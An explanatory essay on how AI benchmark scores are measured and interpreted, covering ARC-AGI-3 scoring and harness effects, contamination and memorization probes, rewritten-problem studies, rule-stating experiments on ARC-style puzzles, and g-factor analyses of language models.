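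To calibrate the games, the Foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play them in 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, all for the first time, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. When the Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game met this standard. The play counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the public games, and 145 of those attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players finished one game, while only two of 14 finished another.

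### How the score compares moves

ARC Prize calls its scoring rule Relative Human Action Efficiency. It counts only moves that affect the game, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves, or run calculations, without losing points. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the system took, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

An unfinished level scores 0. The formula printed in the paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow scores up to 1.32, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026) and *Schema* (2026), which both describe systems that play these games, apply the limit after squaring, as the official scoring program does.

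At launch, the baseline *h* was the number of moves taken by the second-best human player. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the median among players who completed the level, because one lucky run could set the old baseline. It also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that ARC Prize published new versions of fifteen public games on the same day, so public scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

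Suppose five people complete a level, in 14, 18, 20, 31 and 50 moves. The baseline is 20. A system that takes 25 moves scores (20/25)² = 0.64, and one that takes 40 scores 0.25. A system that takes 18 or fewer gets the maximum of 1.15. Under the old rule, the baseline would have been 18, and the system that took 25 moves would have scored 0.52.

Later levels count for more. The score for a game with *n* levels, of which the system completes the first *k*, is

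E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), Σ l × S*ₗ* / (1 + … + n) ),

where S*ₗ* is the score on level *l*. The first term is an upper limit that depends on how far the system got. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a system that never finishes the last level can get at most 15/21, or 71%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

If the system in the example scores 1.15 on the first five levels and 0.64 on the sixth, its weighted average is (1.15 × 15 + 0.64 × 6) / 21 = 1.004, which the limit reduces to 100%. A perfect score therefore doesn't require human efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize said it did when it announced the change.

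Most people would not get a perfect score either, since many never finished their game. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### OpenAI restores the model's memory

When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored 0.5% or less on the semi-private games. The Foundation later examined 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented the results as an explanation of why both had scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved an open conjecture in mathematics but scored only 7.8%, and in July OpenAI investigated why. At first, its researchers also thought the model did not look very bright, because it spent a long time on each move and made little progress.

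After every move, the official harness deleted the reasoning that Sol had done in private before replying, and kept only the moves and the model's brief replies. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, with a record of what it had done but not why.

OpenAI ran Sol again on the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens, since it no longer had to interpret the game again every turn. The 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so it is not the baseline for this increase.

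The comparison is fairly clean because the same model played the same games. But OpenAI changed both settings at once and gave no score for either alone, so we can't tell which mattered more. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in the result. Even with its memory restored, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person, so forgetting explains much, but not all, of its low score.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard set-up, with no provider-specific settings, so that comparisons between companies are fair. The Decoder reported a further dispute about whether ARC Prize had accessed Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface for Claude already had. If so, the set-up was less neutral than it looked, because the same rules can exclude more of one model's features than another's.

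### Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward whatever notes a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. OpenAI had switched on essentially the same two features for Sol.

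ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before replying.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
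| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best for each harness and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 points at max to 80 at low. By policy, ARC Prize uses single runs rather than averages, so differences of a point or two within the adapter column mean little. But the adapter scored far higher at all six levels, which is unlikely to be chance.

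With reasoning set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best score without the adapter. Since there should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, the way each harness handles a long history probably matters a good deal too, though ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately.

In the Standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that work in its private reasoning, which the harness doesn't keep.

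The adapter was also cheaper and faster. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses. On these, it ran about 3.66 times as fast with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### Astra against the human players

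At max effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer. At that average, Astra would take about ten moves on a level where the median successful player took 20.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected before the launch that a machine able to finish the games would still need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. Programs that try everything do still need many more moves.

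The move counts are good evidence that Astra did not solve the games by trial and error, and its notes suggest the same. In the Standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand for recording in one line which mechanisms to extend or retract, by how much and in what order. However, the number of moves is only one measure of efficiency, and the comparison gives Astra unlimited time to think, while ARC Prize asked its human testers to stop after about 20 minutes.

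### Code, log files and a perfect public score

Other harnesses give a model much more than its own memory. PRO-LONG, which ARC Prize also tried with Astra, lets the model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad.

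Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness built on the same research. The harness saves every board to a log file, which the model can search and analyse with scripts it writes. Claude Opus 5 wrote 734 such scripts over the 25 public games and scored 99.95%.

In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced a score of 100% on the public games, also with Opus 5. Its system, AVO, was originally a coding agent that made software run faster on graphics processors. It keeps a lasting memory of earlier results, and a supervisor program redirects the model when it gets stuck. AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 moves, about 12% fewer than *VISTA*'s system needed with the same model.

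In the subtitle of its announcement, NVIDIA presents the result as raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The 30% is the official score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and almost everything else about the two tests differs.

| Model and software | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | 55 semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | 25 public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, retained reasoning and compaction | 25 public | 38.3% |
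| Claude Opus 5, official harness, high effort | 55 semi-private | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, log files and code tools | 25 public | 99.95% |
| Claude Opus 5, AVO | 25 public | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 55 semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 55 semi-private | 99.9% |

NVIDIA warns against treating the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution. Its run used a different reasoning setting, different games and different software.

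The public games are also a much weaker test, because developers can study them. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA did this, and its agent received no description of the rules or goals. But a program with no ability at all can get a perfect public score, so readers have to rely on NVIDIA's account of how its system got its score.

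Frieder avoided part of this problem by entering the ARC Prize competition. The entry used an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The model kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and could read them after the earlier conversation no longer fitted in its memory. One of the selected entries also used a version of the model with further training, so the result cannot be credited to the files alone.

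### Later models

Since September, several other models have come close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one figure for each model without naming the harness, but Faisal reports the leading models' Standard scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Higher reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
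| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The higher scores of the OpenAI and Google models come from provider adapters, and Fable's presumably does too, so the effect is not limited to OpenAI. It also changes the models' ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by about two in the other column, so a company could truthfully advertise either model as the best at ARC-AGI-3.

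### Did the software supply the ability?

Constantin (2026) gives the sceptical reading in her title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Her best evidence is that switching the harness raised Astra's score more than turning its reasoning up from none to max. She also objects to how people used the result. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and explains the different harness in a footnote. Fortune (2026) repeated the comparison, and Constantin admits that her own publication did too. With the official set-up for both models, the increase was still very large, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

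Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, while on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses that work on familiar games do not carry over to new ones. Its example only partly supports this, because the game with the large improvement was not one of the three the researchers had worked with.

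OpenAI argues that the plain harness hid the ability by erasing the model's memory. ARC Prize wrote that people and machines received identical information. That is true of what appeared on the screen, but the human testers could also remember what they had been trying to do on the previous move.

On the evidence so far, OpenAI is mostly right about the Provider Adapter. The adapter contains no rules, hints or strategies for any game, so Astra had to work out for itself what a yellow cell does, and the adapter only let it keep the answer. Memory is also not enough on its own. Sol had the same two features in July and scored 38.3%, while Astra scored at least 96.7% with them. The two models played different sets of games, but Sol had done better on the public set than on the semi-private one, so the choice of set is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points.

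This defence applies less well to harnesses that add something people did not have, such as the ability to run code, and it does not apply at all to a program that replays human moves. People use the word "harness" for all of these, which is one reason the argument has been confused.

The Standard harness still has advantages. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its notes. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that this expectation is reasonable. ARC Prize can also read the notes, whereas it can't check what the sealed reasoning contains. But a score from this harness depends on both working out a game and taking notes on it, so a model that takes poor notes will appear to be poor at working out games.

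Running a finished model with both harnesses shows what it can do under different conditions, but not how it became good at these games. A developer could train a model on thousands of generated games in the same style, as developers can for the earlier ARC puzzles, and that training would affect its results in both runs.

### What a low score can miss

ARC Prize has treated failure on its benchmarks as strong evidence against AGI, but has denied that success would prove AGI. It published its human results when models scored close to zero, and wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

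That reading of failure assumes that a capable system would have passed. With a pass mark of 85%, Astra would have failed at all six effort levels with the Standard harness and passed at all six with the adapter. A tester who had only the Standard harness would have wrongly concluded that Astra could not learn unfamiliar games efficiently, and rerunning the test at a higher effort level would not have corrected the mistake.

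The same doubt applies, to an unknown extent, to the earlier failures. OpenAI published new results only for Sol, so GPT-5.5's 0.4% may have been due mostly to forgetting or mostly to poor reasoning. This is hard to tell from a transcript, because a model that has forgotten its plan makes much the same mistakes as one that never had a plan. In October, ARC Prize listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, although it scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Without knowing the harness, a reader cannot tell whether the model is bad at exploring or could not remember what it had found.

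Low scores are still some evidence of a model's limits. The evidence is stronger when the scores stay low after a tester has removed the likely obstacles, as with Sol's 38.3%, or when a model fails in very different harnesses, as Opus 4.6 did on one of the Duke games. ARC Prize has in effect accepted this. In the launch paper, it promised an official leaderboard without harness-assisted scores, but since Astra it has committed to reporting results from both of its harnesses side by side.

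### Brockman's AGI era

Greg Brockman, who believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, ended his briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios. He left users to decide whether the model met the definition.

Constantin oversimplifies in writing that OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9%, which was a prominent part of the case but not all of it. Brockman posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that models had reached the top of its scale, but Fortune reports that he also saw Astra's ability to use a computer as a possible start of the era. Some coverage made the ARC score look even better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* compared Astra's 99.9% with 48% for the average human, although the first figure comes from the semi-private games and the second from OpenAI's estimate for the public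 ones.

ARC Prize's president, Gregory Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, and the Foundation called the result a step change in what leading models can do. But it kept to the position it had taken at the benchmark's launch and declined to call Astra AGI, because the games are much narrower than the real world. The Foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill open to people, and Astra had shown human efficiency in one kind of game.

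The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a similar point to Information Age. He said the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI", and doubted that there would ever be a single test for all of it. OpenAI's launch tables partly support this. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and came behind Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index of capability. The tables include no human baseline for those two tests, so the lower scores show only that Astra's near-perfect result does not extend to everything else, not that it is worse than people at such work.

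The Foundation had taken this position before any model came close, which counts against the suspicion that it moved the goalposts. But it has lost its simplest argument, Kamradt's claim that there was no AGI because people could solve these problems and AI could not. On ARC-AGI-3, that is no longer true of a model that can remember its own reasoning. The Foundation now has to find other tasks that people can do and AI cannot. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 will require systems to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

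## Experiments that change the questions or inspect the reasoning

A model that remembers its own reasoning may still solve a puzzle in a way the designers never intended. Some researchers test for this by changing a question's wording, numbers or pictures while keeping the skill it requires. A model with that skill should do about as well as before, but one that has memorised the answer, or learned a trick that fits only the original, should do worse. Other researchers ask the model to state the rule behind its answer, then they check both.

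### Rewritten problems

Two 2024 studies based on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, did much to popularise the first method. One, GSM1k, used new problems of the same style and difficulty. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K for some model families and almost unchanged for others. The other study, GSM-Symbolic, mainly changed the names and numbers in 100 of the original problems. One version also added an irrelevant clause, for example that three of a baker's twelve rolls were slightly burnt. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

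Later models handle many of these changes better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each at several strengths. The stronger models handle most changes in format and wording, but they still tend to answer questions whose premises are impossible. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), which tested models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5, average accuracy fell as the new story became less like the original, even when the numbers and calculations stayed the same. *FormInv* (2026) found that nine models were inconsistent across equivalent wordings of mathematical theorems, and more so on harder theorems. The two reasoning models were the most consistent on those harder theorems.

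Programming tests show the same pattern in newer models. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 programming tasks written from scratch, which limits contamination. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran both versions on two models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have been tuned to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Testing people, or a model known never to have been exposed to the originals, would help distinguish these explanations.

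### Separating exposure from difficulty

Opoku and Banahene write the problem as an equation:

Δ = τ + b.

Here Δ is the drop in accuracy from the public question to a reworded one, τ is the part due to earlier exposure, and b is the drop that the rewording would cause anyway. The tester observes only Δ. In one study of HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, models with no known exposure did about 21 points worse on paraphrases. A 20-point drop on that test would therefore be no evidence of contamination. One proposed way to estimate b is to reword private questions that no model can have seen and measure the drop in accuracy.

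Rewording questions can also fail to reveal contamination. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Compared with questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the wording the models had seen and by 19 points on paraphrases they had not seen. Comparing the two versions would therefore reveal only 6 of the 25 points. The paraphrases kept the same numbers and answers, so a model that had learned the problem still benefited. The comparison misses an estimated 76% of the effect, with a wide interval from 50% to 113%, so it would miss half even at the lower end.

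Testers can instead compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that earlier questions leaked into the training data, provided that the later questions are no harder and the developer reported the cutoff correctly.

A memorization probe tests whether a model can reproduce leaked test text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses this kind of probe on four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Each model received some solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test set, in order and with the official answers, although none of them was in its input. It also reproduced a typing error, "examble". By a strict matching rule, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval,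 a set of short programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

The study then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This drop overstates the effect of the leaks, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those questions without them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, and the study concludes that strong results do not depend on leaked tests. That conclusion is too strong, because a model may benefit from having trained on a question it cannot recite, as the experiment with paraphrases showed.

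A model's answers can also suggest that it has seen hidden grading rules. The same study gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. On nine of them, the model stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one. When asked to list its instructions for a music task, Kimi gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Harmony textbooks give such ranges too, so Kimi could have made an informed guess, whereas the misspelled "examble" is very unlikely to be a guess.

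### Humanity's First Exam

Even without contamination, a single correct answer may not reflect a dependable skill. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill.

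Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four attempts at a question would all be right. If *c* of the six answers are correct, this chance is the number of ways to choose four of the *c* correct answers, divided by 15, the number of ways to choose any four of the six. With five correct answers, it is 5/15, or one third. A family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers the score from 100% to 33%.

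| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | Four tries at all four variants, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers for a family of questions had to be right. Erratic answers explain little of that drop, since repeating the same question lowered the average only from 96.9% to 95.5%. Most of the rest arises because one failed question fails its whole family. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions, each in a different family, would be perfectly consistent and still score 88%.

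The failures also do not show that the models lack the skills. When a leading model failed a family, it usually got only one question wrong. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were few errors on the other three questions. Although that variant had passed its writers' checks, it was presumably harder for models in some way the writers had not noticed.

About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. On Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the reasoning effort from low to high added 42 points in mathematics and symbolic tasks but only 3 in vision. The clearest signs of a shortcut appeared in only 8% of wrong answers, where a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose key detail the writers had changed.

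Kelly and colleagues also gave each original question to four people, who got 90.8% right without calculators. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If their mistakes were random, a person would get four such questions right in a row only 68% of the time, and 16 only 21% of the time. Real mistakes are probably not random, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people were only moderately consistent when they saw questions they had earlier got wrong. So the 86% doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people, even on questions that the writers selected because earlier models had failed them.

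The exam does show that people and models find different things hard. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. The models almost always managed logical deduction, where people did worst, but were weak at counting objects, which people found easy.

### The rules behind correct grids

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used the second method in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles that team member Melanie Mitchell had helped to create. Its 480 test grids cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The models had to give both an output grid and a rule in words.

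The team classified the rules as intended if they captured the concept behind the puzzle, unintended if they fitted the examples but missed the concept, and incorrect if they did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, Claude gave the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule fitted every example but gave the wrong final grid. In another puzzle, where the task was to find the middle colour, Claude and Gemini used a rule about the least common colour numbers and happened to get the right answer.

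When the models read the grids as text and could run Python code, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was 19% for Claude and 7% for people. But the team could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids, because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, close to o3's. The true figure is probably much lower, but we can't tell from these data. People also saw the grids as coloured pictures, and nobody knows whether they would use number tricks if they had to read them as digits.

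Some correct grids came with a rule other than the intended one, and some wrong grids came with the intended rule. The table's figures for intended rules include cases where the grid was wrong. The text figures combine the shares that Beger and colleagues published for correct and incorrect grids.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
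|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With text inputs, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended rule, by 18 and 14 points respectively. It slightly understated this for Claude, which stated the intended rule as often as o3 did despite being 20 points less accurate. Some of Claude's errors were only in formatting. In a run without Python, accepting correct grids in the wrong layout would have raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 72.5%.

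With images, accuracy understated what all three models could do. They often found the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Gemini stated the intended rule for nearly a quarter of the puzzles, though its image score alone would suggest that it could hardly do them.

### From a stated rule to the rule in use

A model may use one rule to produce a grid and state a different one. The team checked whether each stated rule matched its grid, and it did in more than 90% of cases. This makes the stated rules reasonable evidence of how the model worked, but when two rules lead to the same grid, a match doesn't show which one the model used. The team also ran part of the test three times, and the stated rule fell into the same class every time for only 54% to 56% of the test grids, so each label describes one answer rather than a consistent strategy.

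An unintended rule that gives the right grid may fail on the next one. In one puzzle, o3 decided which cells to recolour by looking for the largest colour number. This worked because the designers happened to give the relevant colour the larger number in both examples, and it would have failed if they had picked other colours.

Changing the puzzle in this way combines the two methods. Beger and colleagues made a simple change of this kind by replacing the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the puzzles logically the same. Over two runs, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour code had shown that it had been exposed to the benchmark, but not how that exposure affected its scores. This experiment comes closer to measuring such an effect.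 Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on ARC, but it may instead have occurred because models have read far more grids of digits than grids of punctuation, whatever the source.

Researchers can also test whether a model grasps a rule without relying on its description of the rule. *PotARCin* (2026), a later benchmark by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, tests a model's grasp of each rule in five ways, partly with examples deliberately made to break the rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software to generate 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The eight language models they tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. Contamination may explain part of that gap, but some new puzzles also require more complicated output.

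The best of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of all the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If it had understood each rule either fully or not at all, both figures would have been 63%. Careless slips explain some of the difference, since a model that knew every rule but got one grid in eight wrong would complete all ten only 26% of the time. But such a model would solve 87.5% of the grids, so Qwen probably also used many rules that worked only for some grids.

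Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations. In the middle layers, puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar representations than puzzles that needed different ones in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. So the model represents something more abstract than the grid's appearance, though the researchers caution that they have not shown it uses this information to solve the puzzles.

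They also trained VARC, a network with only 18 million parameters, on example pairs from these puzzles and tested it on the same ten grids. It solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles after training on three examples per puzzle, and in 58%, more than twice Qwen's figure, after training on 24. Training on more examples of each rule can therefore raise even this stricter score.

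## Statistical studies of what benchmark scores predict

With enough training, VARC completed more puzzles than Qwen, but VARC can only fill in coloured grids, while Qwen can also write letters and debug code. Puzzle scores alone don't show this difference, so both systems need to be given other tests. Statistical studies compare dozens or hundreds of models across several tests to see which scores rise and fall together, as psychologists have done with people since 1904.

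### Four kinds of validity

Nobody can observe reasoning or intelligence directly, so researchers have to check indirectly whether a test measures what it is named for. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes the usual checks, which come from psychology.

Content validity means that the questions cover the whole property, including the parts that are hard to test. A driving test in an empty car park would lack it because it would leave out driving in traffic. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the AI capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned a model's tendency to make things up. No question concerned a model's ability to evade human oversight or copy itself.

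A test has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test, as school exam scores might predict university grades. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a case where predictive validity failed. Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure attitudes. Models that scored as more sexist also tended to score as more racist, as the theory behind the questionnaires predicts. But models that scored as more sexist tended to behave in less sexist ways in matching practical tasks, and the same was true of racism.

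Convergent validity means that tests of the same property agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different properties agree less. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports correlations between benchmark scores across language models released from 2019 to 2025. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, has a correlation of 0.96 with the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, which is excellent convergent validity. But BBH has the same correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so on this evidence a high BBH score is no better an indicator of reasoning than of knowledge.

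### The g factor in people

People's results on almost all mental tests correlate positively. Someone who remembers long lists of words is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and at picturing how a shape would look upside down. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single factor, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explains it.

One way to extract such a factor is to calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, then find the weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. Statisticians call this total the first principal component. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, its share of the variation is

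[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

The first principal component explains 20% of the variance in scores on five unrelated tests, but 52% if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4. The second figure is within the 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people. The *g* factor is also quite stable, since sets of tests that researchers designed independently produce *g* factors with a correlation above 0.95. It strongly predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

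None of this proves that a single mental capacity causes *g*. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that test scores could correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of minor skills. If each test uses a random half of 1,000 unrelated skills, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 skills, and their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. The first component of five such tests would account for 60% of the variation, as much as in real data, although none of the skills is general. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that would cause it. Researchers agree that the pattern exists but still argue about its cause.

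### A stronger factor in language models

Language models have a common factor too, and it is stronger than the human one. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found that the general factor accounts for 94% of the variation in total scores, compared with 85% or a little more for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In Krakauer's data, the first component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.

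Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their tests were fairly similar, which probably inflated the factor, and they would expect a true AGI to do well on spatial tests as well as verbal ones. According to Krakauer, they prefer the term "general achievement" because the results resemble the knowledge people accumulate more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

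Models that are good at one thing might be good at others for several ordinary reasons. Larger models trained with more computation tend to do better at nearly everything. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers try to improve on the same benchmarks. Release date also makes scores rise together, just as primary school children with bigger feet know more words because feet and vocabularies both grow with age.

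Differences in model age alone can produce a factor as strong as Krakauer's. Suppose five benchmarks measure unrelated skills, and equal numbers of models from two different years take them. The older models average 30% on every benchmark and the newer ones 80%. Within each year, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points and are uncorrelated with scores on the others. With both years combined, every pair of benchmarks would still have a correlation of about 0.86, and the first component would account for 89% of the variation.

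Krakauer recognises this problem and also analysed shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, then 80% among seven models, then 64% among four from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that models were beginning to specialise, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recall. He calls the results preliminary and says four models cannot confirm a second factor. The 64% figure is even weaker evidence than this caveat implies, because with four models and four tests, random scores would give a first component of about 60% on average.

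These explanations are compatible with a real common factor. If more computation improves a model at everything, its score on one test is evidence about its scores on the others. For language models as a group, these correlations count against the view of some philosophers that machine abilities will be so uneven that a few good results would be little evidence about the rest. But the correlations come from models that improved in the usual way, by getting bigger and training on more text, so they give no reason to expect VARC to be good at anything outside its puzzles.

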